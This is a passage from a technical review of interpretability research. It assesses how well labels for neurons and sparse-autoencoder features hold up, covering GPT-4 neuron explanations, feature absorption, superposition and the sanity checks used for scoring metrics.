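A neuron with a low score may still be meaningful. It may respond to several unrelated things, which are hard to fit into a short explanation, or to something that people have no word for. The explanation may also be bad. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4's scores improved when it thought of possible counterexamples and used them to revise its explanations. The 1.7% therefore measures how well GPT-4 could explain neurons in 2023, and it may be far from the share of neurons that are meaningful.

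A high score is also hard to interpret. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that the score depends on a second language model that nobody fully understands, so it may reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns instead of the quality of the explanation. (Researchers have since developed other ways of scoring explanations.)

OpenAI also acknowledged that the scores measure a correlation, so even a high-scoring explanation might fail on different texts, and that they don't measure what the neuron does for the rest of the network. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the network capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

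### The most confident explanations, tested again

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked explanations with high confidence scores from GPT-4. They randomly selected 300 of the approximately 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8.

They tested each explanation for misses and false alarms. To find misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire and checked whether these fitted the explanation. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

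The average hit rate was 64%, so the neurons did not activate for about a third of the words that should have activated them. The average precision was 50%, so about half of what did activate them in the test didn't fit the explanation. The paper calls the hit rate "precision" and the precision "recall", because it treats the explanation as the predictor.

The explanation for one neuron was "days of the week", but the neuron fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence and not for "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, explained as "color-related words", responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta".

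These explanations could score so well because the score came from only ten passages per neuron, the five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only for "2000" but has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. But if one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is only about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never affect the score. This is the same problem as with top-activating examples, but it is easy to miss here because the result is a precise number.

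Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's scores did not predict which explanations would do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). But all of these scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a score that doesn't distinguish between explanations this highly rated could still be useful over its full range.

The test is also harsh because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had claimed only that the best explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activations, and weak activations may matter much less to the later layers, as the curve-detector team argued for neuron 3b:379. A higher threshold would probably have increased precision but lowered the hit rate, which was already only 64%. The precision figure also depends on the mix of sentences in the test, so it doesn't estimate how often the neurons' firing matches their explanations in ordinary text.

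The explanations still matched their neurons much better than chance. When Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons, the F1 score, which combines hit rate and precision, fell from 0.56 to zero. "Days of the week" describes the neuron poorly but gives some information about when it fires.

The second part of the study tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL should continue "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Huang and colleagues recorded a neuron's activation for the first sentence and inserted it while the model processed the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should then output 2001. This is a more specific test than ablation, because damage to the model might stop it from outputting 2024 but would be very unlikely to make it output 2001.

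They used tasks that involve numbers, verbs, times and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of increasing shares of them, from the top 1% to all. One ranking used GPT-4's explanations and scores, one was random, and one used direct measurements of which neurons fired for words that fitted the concept but not for other words in the test.

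On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had no more effect than random ones, though they had somewhat more on numbers. The neurons with the best direct match had a much larger effect on every task. In the first layer, the top fifth of them accounted for about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Some of their advantage may arise because the team chose them using the test sentences, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from other text.

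Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's answer. A defender could argue that this test is too strict. If 300 neurons each carry a little information about the year, swapping one of them will do nothing, even though "years" may be a fair description of all 300. The experiment on groups of neurons is harder to dismiss, because it swapped many neurons with suitable explanations at once and still did no better than chance on most tasks.

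The success of the direct match suggests that the model uses neurons that track these concepts. However, these neurons work in groups of hundreds, and GPT-4's explanations were not a good way to find them. For editing how GPT-2 XL handles verb tenses, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random.

### A neuron for each language

Later claims have often been about groups of neurons, which avoids the objection that one neuron can't do much alone. Several teams have reported that language models trained on many languages contain neurons specific to one language. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) summarises this work and reports that switching such neurons off badly damages a model's multilingual ability.

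If the neurons hold what a model has learned about a language such as Swahili, strengthening them might help it with tasks in that language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) tested this idea on models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, which do worse in languages with little training text. The researchers used existing methods to find the neurons for a language, then changed their activations in various ways while the model judged whether one sentence follows from another or found the answer to a question in a passage.

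For languages with little training text, accuracy improved by less than one percentage point overall. Earlier studies had shown that changing these neurons can strongly affect the text a model generates, but this study found no consistent effect on how well the model did the tasks.

The result counts against one reading of the claim, that the neurons hold an ability the model could use more fully, but it doesn't show that they fail to track the language. Neurons could represent which language the model is reading, or which one it should write in, without helping it decide whether one sentence follows from another.

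In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), other researchers report a similar result from a different test. In one experiment, they identified a language's neurons using the same test questions on which they later measured performance. This should have given amplification the best possible chance of helping, but it brought no improvement. The researchers thought the questions might have contained too little text to identify the right neurons, which weakens this evidence.

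*CRANE* (2026) proposes defining language-specific neurons by their effects rather than by when they fire. Under this definition, a group of neurons is specific to a language if interfering with it harms the model's performance in that language more than in others. This would exclude neurons that are merely active when the model reads Swahili, for example, and neurons that the model needs for every language.

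Some recent claims look fairly good by this kind of standard. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the neurons for a culture mainly made the model worse at predicting texts about that culture, and that removing random neurons had almost no effect. Removing only the neurons that were specific to a culture and not to a language still caused about 76% of the damage.

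The evidence in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) is more dramatic but less specific. The researchers identified 5,228 of 458,752 neurons as connected with grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. Switching these off changed the category of the model's next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when they switched off the same number of random neurons in each layer. But a model that had stopped working properly would also often produce a word of a different category. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that removing the noun neurons mainly affects nouns, or compare them with other equally active neurons.

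Some researchers still name neurons without intervening on them. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) studied a model trained to recognise emotions, using sentences in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. They looked for neurons whose activations differed most between emotions and described some as "sadness-sensitive". About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons responded consistently in all four languages.

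Comparing four languages is a useful check, similar to using several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended. But Singh and colleagues also treated the entries of a sentence embedding from the second-to-last layer as neurons, and they didn't compare them with random directions. They leave to future work whether the model needs these neurons to recognise emotions.

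## 2022 to 2026: superposition, and the same doubts about sparse autoencoder features

The InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55, named after its layer and number, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues also traced one case of the network mixing features in this way. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of forming a better car detector.

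They suggested that this saves neurons. A photograph rarely shows a car and a dog in the same spot, so a later layer can usually distinguish them using the pattern across several neurons. If this account of superposition is right, a neuron that fires for both dogs and cars shows only that the two features share it, and the network may still have a separate feature for each.

### Five features in two neurons

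To find out whether networks do this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones on artificial data, so they knew what the features were. In one case the network had to compress five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones with one number each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

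The corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from its centre. If the first of two neurons points along feature 1, its activation for any feature is the cosine of that feature's angle from feature 1, and the second neuron's activation is the sine of the same angle.

| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
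| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The second neuron is polysemantic, since it responds strongly to feature 2 and fairly strongly to feature 3. The first neuron responds mainly to feature 1, but also weakly to features 2 and 5. If only one feature is ever present at a time, its top-activating examples will all contain feature 1, so it will look purer than it is.

A later unit can still recover feature 1 by taking the first neuron's activation, subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero. This gives 0.69 when only feature 1 is present and zero when only one of the others is. The method can fail when features occur together. If only features 1 and 3 are present, the first neuron's activation is 0.19, and the later unit misses feature 1. Superposition therefore works well only for rare features. If features occur independently and always at full strength, the unit misses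 feature 1 about 2% of the times it appears when each feature is present 1% of the time, and 37.5% when each is present half the time.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the large layers of real networks could represent many more features than they have neurons, with much less overlap between features than in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small networks, but thought it very unclear how much of what they found would apply to large ones.

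Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to represent them separately. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) add in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that neurons can become polysemantic by accident, even in a network with random weights.

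### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the features

If features are directions that overlap, researchers have to find those directions without knowing what they are or how many there are. Gorton's search for the missing curve detectors used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this purpose. It has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

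$$z=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, $x$ might have 2,304 entries and $z$ 73,728. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises activity, so that only a few SAE features fire for any input. Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild $x$ in countless ways, most of which would mean nothing to anyone. Researchers hope that the solution with the fewest active features uses the same features as the network. (Some designs drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ strongest features for each input.)

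The early results were encouraging. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a study by Bricken and colleagues found features for such things as DNA sequences and legal terms in small language models, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Other teams then trained autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

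In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) give evidence for SAE features that does not depend on anyone finding them meaningful. They trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 artificial features, starting from different random weights. The two networks in each pair mixed their shared features differently, so hardly any neuron in one had a close match in the other. With 16 or 32 neurons per network, SAE features matched much better than neurons did. The match was nearly perfect in the 32-neuron pair, where both networks had learned nearly all the features. With 8 neurons the match got worse, perhaps because the two networks had learned few features in common.

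This may help explain why Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks do not learn the same neurons, since such networks could share features but distribute them differently across neurons. But Longon and colleagues knew that there were 64 features and gave each autoencoder exactly that many, which nobody can do with a real network because the number of features is unknown.

### Meaningful features in networks that nobody trained

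Le and colleagues had checked whether any unit in the untrained network matched their face unit. Heap and colleagues ran the corresponding test on autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, made copies with random weights, and trained autoencoders on the originals and the copies. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used another language model, Llama 3.1, to write an explanation of each. They then gave Llama passages with some words marked and used it to classify, from the explanation, whether the marked words were the ones that made the feature fire.

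For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new list of random numbers for each word, even when a word was repeated. Scores then dropped almost to chance.

This control suggests why the random networks did so well. In most of them, "Paris" still enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random weights don't erase that regularity. An autoencoder can learn a feature from it, and "fires on the word Paris" is then a correct explanation of that feature. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract.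 Yet the explanation scores for the two sets of features were similar.

Heap and colleagues first titled their study *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, then retitled it to blame the metrics. They say that autoencoders may capture more from trained networks than from random ones. They also cite two comparisons in which the trained network clearly did better, one by Bricken and colleagues on single-layer transformers and one by Karvonen and colleagues on networks trained on chess games.

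### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In a second, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values; these weights largely determine when each feature fires. In a third, the decoder's directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

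They compared these versions with ordinary autoencoders on four tests. One measured how much of the variation in Gemma-2-2B's activations the autoencoder could reproduce. Another involved changing what the model wrote, for instance by swapping SAE feature activations between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still write that people there speak French.

| Test (1 is perfect) | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near a random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
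|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

In the third test, a language model used a written explanation of a feature to predict whether it would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. In the fourth, researchers picked the single SAE feature that best indicated a concept such as a text's sentiment or topic. At one setting, accuracy was 0.70 with both ordinary and fixed random directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

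They conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders, but this is mainly true of the version whose directions could move, which isn't very random. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated direction, so training can move it much closer to a real feature. This version's encoder could also learn when to fire. The versions with fixed parts did clearly worse at reproducing activations and at editing. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had explanations that were right more than 70% of the time.

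Fixed random directions' score of around 0.6 on editing is still surprising. A likely reason is that the test doesn't depend on any single feature. It uses training to choose which of the 73,728 activations to swap, and a well-chosen group can produce a useful change even if none of its members means anything.

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data to check whether autoencoders recover the right features. They mixed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers. About 20 features were present at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per input, recovered 43%.

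The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so the failure is less severe than the percentages suggest. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all appearances. An autoencoder that finds only those will describe a good part of a typical input correctly but miss nearly all the rare features. However, an autoencoder can also reconstruct activations fairly well from features that are almost all wrong. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still reproduced about 67% of the variation.

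### The feature for S that skips "short"

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for SAE features that track the first letter of a word. Spelling has clear right answers, so a feature's errors are easy to count. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seemed to track words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired for most of these words but not for "short", although the model can spell "short" correctly.

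A different feature, 1085, fired instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but it fired about five times as strongly as 6510 usually does, so it contributed about the same amount. Removing feature 1085 made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing the feature had little effect. The information about the letter had moved into the feature for the word, which they call absorption.

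The penalty on activity explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for the initial S and one for the word. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, at a cost of $2\lambda$. If it uses a single feature whose direction points halfway between them, it needs one activation of

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$$

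and pays only $1.41\lambda$ for an equally good result. Training therefore favours an S feature that stays silent whenever a feature for a specific S word can do the job. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the autoencoder merged the two directions and left a gap in the more general feature.

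They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing the size of the autoencoder or the strength of the penalty did not solve the problem. Letter features tended to have high precision and low hit rates in autoencoders with few active features, and the opposite in those with many.

Someone who had read a hundred top-activating examples for feature 6510 would have no reason to test it on the word "short". This matters most when someone wants to use a feature to warn of a problem. Chanin and colleagues mention features for bias or deceptive behaviour, where the missed cases could be the most important ones.

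### "Starts with B", or "B near the start"

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the spelling test to 36 autoencoders and all 26 letters, which gives 936 pairs. For each pair they took the most selective SAE feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with the letter. Only 5% of these features roughly matched their letter. The most common result, in 55% of the pairs, was a feature that fired on a median of 97% of the tokens beginning with the letter, but on 2.7 times as many tokens overall as begin with it. By these medians, only about 36% of the tokens it fired on began with the letter.

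Choosing the feature with the best F1 score for each letter again gave a match for only 5% of pairs. The low match rate is therefore probably not due to the original selection rule, which requires a high hit rate and so favours broad features.

The extra tokens followed a pattern. The feature for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and features for other letters often fired on tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues think these features track something like "the letter near the start". Earlier researchers could defend the Monarch butterfly unit in the same way, by saying that the feature is real and only its name is wrong. Here a count at least partly supports the better name. Each letter's feature fired on 25% to 90% of the tokens that had the letter second but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens that had it in neither place. Still, no simple description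 fitted well, and even the better ones had a typical F1 score of only 0.55 to 0.65 over the whole vocabulary.

A rule that a language model wrote for the B feature scored 0.93 on a small test of held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Broad explanations score too high on test sets with equal numbers of firing and silent tokens, because these sets contain few of the tokens that would produce false alarms. The prediction test that Korznikov and colleagues used, with 50 passages of each kind, has the same weakness.

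Zhang and colleagues also interpret absorption differently. In one of their autoencoders, the S feature missed 682 tokens that begin with S, and a single other feature had absorbed 306 of them. That feature fires for "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic", and only 56% of its tokens begin with S. It therefore overlaps with "starts with S" rather than being a special case of it, as "short" is. Where the two features overlap, the autoencoder uses the more specific one.

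Zhang and colleagues report that 99.99% of absorbing features lie neither inside nor around the letter feature they replace. This is partly automatic, since a feature that fires in place of another can hardly lie inside it. Stronger evidence for their account is that about half of the tokens that activate absorbing features don't begin with the letter. On this account, SAE features divide up language much as we do but seldom in exactly the same way, and a feature looks polysemantic or incomplete partly because of the human concepts we compare it with. They cite a 2026 essay in which Cammarata, who labelled the curve images, argues that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect a single coherent pattern.

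### Features said to track reasoning

Letters are a simple test case, but several teams have made the more ambitious claim that some SAE features represent reasoning. They picked the features whose activations differed most between texts in which a model works through a problem step by step and texts that contain no such steps. But step-by-step texts also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that only detected "wait" could be picked too.

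In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues argue that the penalty on activity makes such features especially likely. Imagine that the activations for a reasoning text have one part of size 1 along a single "wait" direction, and another part, also of total size 1, spread over 100 other directions because people can phrase the same argument in so many ways. Each of those directions gets only about 0.1. In the idealised case that they analyse, the penalty reduces every value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero:

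$$z=\max\left(0,\;|h|-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the original value along a direction and $z$ is the size of what remains. With $\lambda=0.4$, the "wait" direction keeps 0.8, while nearly all the others drop to zero. The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue but loses the reasoning, even though it had the right directions for both.

Ma and colleagues then tested candidate features in 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into texts that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model searched for counterexamples by writing texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and by rewording reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated it.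 No feature passed all the tests.

These tests are strict, and the first may be stricter than it looks, because it measures how much the inserted words raise a feature's activation relative to the standard deviation of its activations on texts without reasoning. If a feature is nearly always inactive on those texts, that standard deviation is tiny. If inserting "wait" raised the feature's average activation from 0 to 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect would count as large, even if the feature averaged 5 on real reasoning.

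A determined search for counterexamples would probably find them for many good features too. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 change their activations by several standard deviations in response to barely visible changes in a curve, yet few people now doubt that they detect curves. The candidates may therefore still have something to do with reasoning. But so many features picked in this way respond to a few inserted words that a difference in activation between two kinds of text is poor evidence that a feature tracks reasoning.

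In some of the earlier studies, strengthening such features made models reason at greater length and with more confidence, which defenders can cite as evidence that the features represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues reply that strengthening a "wait" feature would make the model write "wait" more often, which could change the style and length of its answers even if the feature did not represent any reasoning. In their own small experiment, strengthening the features hardly changed the model's benchmark results.

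### Different features from each training run

Researchers have also questioned whether there is a definite set of SAE features to discover. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn different features. Leask and colleagues argued the same year that autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning a single right set of features for analysing a network. Szegedy and colleagues had raised much the same problem about neurons in 2013.

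One of the autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues examined had two features for an initial L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. Neither this pair nor a single "starts with L" feature is obviously correct, and which is more useful depends on what one wants to know. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption and instability between training runs among the recognised failure modes of autoencoders.

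Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) respond to these doubts in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by arguing that a network may represent a concept as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Many of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. In Llama 3.1, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for ages and temperatures also vary smoothly.

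An autoencoder can capture such a shape with a small group of features that fire together all along it, or with separate features that each respond to one stretch. If four features of the second kind covered a circle of colours, one training run might centre them on red, yellow, green and blue, and another on the colours in between. The two runs would have no feature in common, yet both could describe the circle equally well. On this account, differences between training runs are expected and don't show that the underlying concept is unreal. It would also explain why strengthening a single SAE feature often has little effect or breaks the model's output, since this pushes the model's activations in a straight line, which soon takes them off the curve.

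In one experiment, they calculated the model's average activations for "Wednesday" and for "Thursday" and moved its activations gradually from one to the other. The probabilities for its next word changed smoothly along the way. They had similar success with other concepts, including colours and temperatures. This is good evidence that the shapes affect what the model does.

It is weaker as a defence of SAE features, because the researchers calculated the averages from examples they had chosen for the purpose, without using an autoencoder. If they are right, the network does have meaningful concepts, but a single SAE feature usually represents only part of one. They found that autoencoders often divide up a shape badly, with several redundant features in one place and needlessly fine distinctions in another. They are developing methods to find groups of features that belong together, but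 call this approach unreliable for now. The idea of a curve also doesn't readily explain why the S feature is inactive on "short", whereas the penalty on activity does.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of SAE features on 15 concepts, consisting of ten kinds of object in photographs and the five star ratings in restaurant and shop reviews. They counted a group as firing only when all its members fired. In one autoencoder, the best single feature for the tench, a fish, had an F1 score of 0.446, while a group of five features scored 0.768. With the standard autoencoder design, a group scored best for 13 of the 15 concepts. But when they also considered a design that keeps a fixed number of features per input, a single feature from that design had the highest score overall for 12 of the 15. How well a single feature appears to capture a concept therefore depends partly on which kind of autoencoder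 researchers use.

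## How a claim about a unit is tested now

The central issue in each dispute so far was a check that the original report had left out. These checks form a sequence of six steps, and none of the studies described so far completed all six.

1. State the concept before looking at the test data.
2. Measure both hits and false alarms over the unit's whole range of activations.
3. Repeat the measurement on other datasets.
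4. Compare the result with random directions in the same layer and with an untrained network.
5. Change the input, so that the concept appears without the things that usually go along with it, and those things appear without the concept.
6. Intervene on the unit and check whether the network's output changes as the label predicts.

### Four requirements from neuroscience

Neuroscientists ask for much the same evidence. According to Pohl and colleagues, a brain response that represents a feature should be sensitive to that feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processes use it.

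They define the first three with entropy, $H(x)=-\sum_i p(x_i)\log p(x_i)$, which measures how uncertain someone is about $x$. $H(s\mid r)$ is the uncertainty about $s$ that remains once they know $r$, and the mutual information $I(s;r)=H(s)-H(s\mid r)$ is the reduction. For a feature $s$, a response $r$ and some other feature $n$:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)},\qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

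All three run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high if the response reveals most of what there is to know about the feature, and specificity is high if little else changes the response. Invariance is 1 if $n$ makes no difference to the response among inputs with the same $s$. (Doctors use "sensitivity" and "specificity" for the true-positive and true-negative rates of a test, which are different quantities.)

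Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example where invariance matters. In a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, one neuron responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its X-rays, but it is taken to represent lung opacity, a cloudy patch on the image. If that hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases, the neuron will look both sensitive to opacity and fairly specific to it.

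One way to find the mistake is to compare the neuron's activation on cloudy and clear lungs using only unmarked X-rays. If the activation no longer differs, the neuron was responding to the markings. But a dataset may contain very few cloudy, unmarked X-rays, so it is often easier to edit the images by erasing the markings from some and adding them to others. Both methods only test for features that someone has already thought of, such as the markings.

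The fourth requirement is about cause and effect. It is hard to test in a brain, where many methods can silence cells but can't make them fire in a chosen pattern. In an artificial network, researchers can set any unit to any value.

### One framework for many scores

Most studies of artificial networks score a unit's label instead of calculating entropies, and different teams have used very different scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brought the methods of 19 studies into one framework and compared 18 scores.

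Nearly all methods for testing a claim about a unit compare two lists. One holds the unit's activation for each input. The other gives the degree to which the concept is present in each input, from 0 to 1, according to human raters, a labelled dataset or another model. The score is calculated from the two lists. When online workers judge whether the pictures that activate a unit most fit a label, they fill in a small part of the second list, and the score is precision at a very high activation threshold. When GPT-4 predicts activations from its own explanation, its predictions are the second list, and the score is their correlation with the first.

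A small example shows why the choice matters. Take six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires for the first three. "Pet" is the right label. But "animal" also has perfect precision, because every picture that makes the unit fire shows an animal, and "dog" has a perfect hit rate, because the unit fires for every dog. Intersection over union gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". (The paper calls precision "recall" and the hit rate "precision", because it treats the label as predicting the unit. The terms keep their earlier meanings here.)

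Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for the scores used to judge whether a concept label fits a unit. The missing-labels check deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels check adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score if the original concept was right. They ran both checks on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a scoring method had to give noticeably lower scores for more than 90% of the units in every version of the test.

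| Score | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Area under the curve, as for the Jennifer Aniston cell | 52.8% | 99.99% | fails |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
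| Correlation on top and random inputs, as for GPT-4's explanations | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |

(The percentages are for the real units.)

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a concept is present in 100 of 100,000 inputs and a unit matches it perfectly, deleting half the labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%. Many units fire on far fewer than 1% of inputs, so a score that fails on rare concepts is of little use for them.

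In a second comparison, the team used units whose concepts they already knew, mostly output units that training had assigned to a class. They measured how well each score ranked the right labels above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation on all inputs did best, at 0.88, followed by the F1 score and intersection over union (both 0.81), precision (0.67), and correlation on top and random inputs (0.66). The team warned that hidden units might behave differently.

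Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. Network Dissection's overlap score passes, for example, but this does nothing to justify its low cut-off.

The framework also clarifies why some tests with generated inputs have incomplete labels. Some teams generate pictures of a concept and treat every picture in an ordinary dataset as a negative example, but some of those ordinary pictures will contain the concept too. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by searching existing text for false alarms.

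### A poor label with a perfect test result

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs. The concept in its label is present in 200 of those 1,000 inputs and in 250 of all 100,000.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{200}{1000}=0.20,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{200}{250}=0.80$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.20\times 0.80}{0.20+0.80}=0.32$$

If we only record whether the unit fires, its sensitivity by the neuroscientists' definition is 0.47 and its specificity is 0.15. The label is poor because four out of five firings are unrelated to the label.

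Now suppose that the unit's strongest activations all come from inputs with the concept, and that a researcher tests the label on the 50 strongest inputs and 50 random ones. The label fits all of the top 50. Among the random 50, each input has a 0.85% chance of being a mistake (800 false alarms and 50 misses in 100,000). The chance of drawing none is

$$(1-0.0085)^{50}\approx 0.65$$

So about two times in three, the label gets all 100 inputs right.

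The two sanity checks would do little to reveal this problem. The extra-labels check shows that testing on top and random inputs gives overly broad labels too high a score, but this label is too narrow. The missing-labels check makes labels too narrow, but it deletes them at random, so about half of the top inputs lose theirs and the score drops. In the example, the unexplained firings are all weaker ones, which the test rarely samples.

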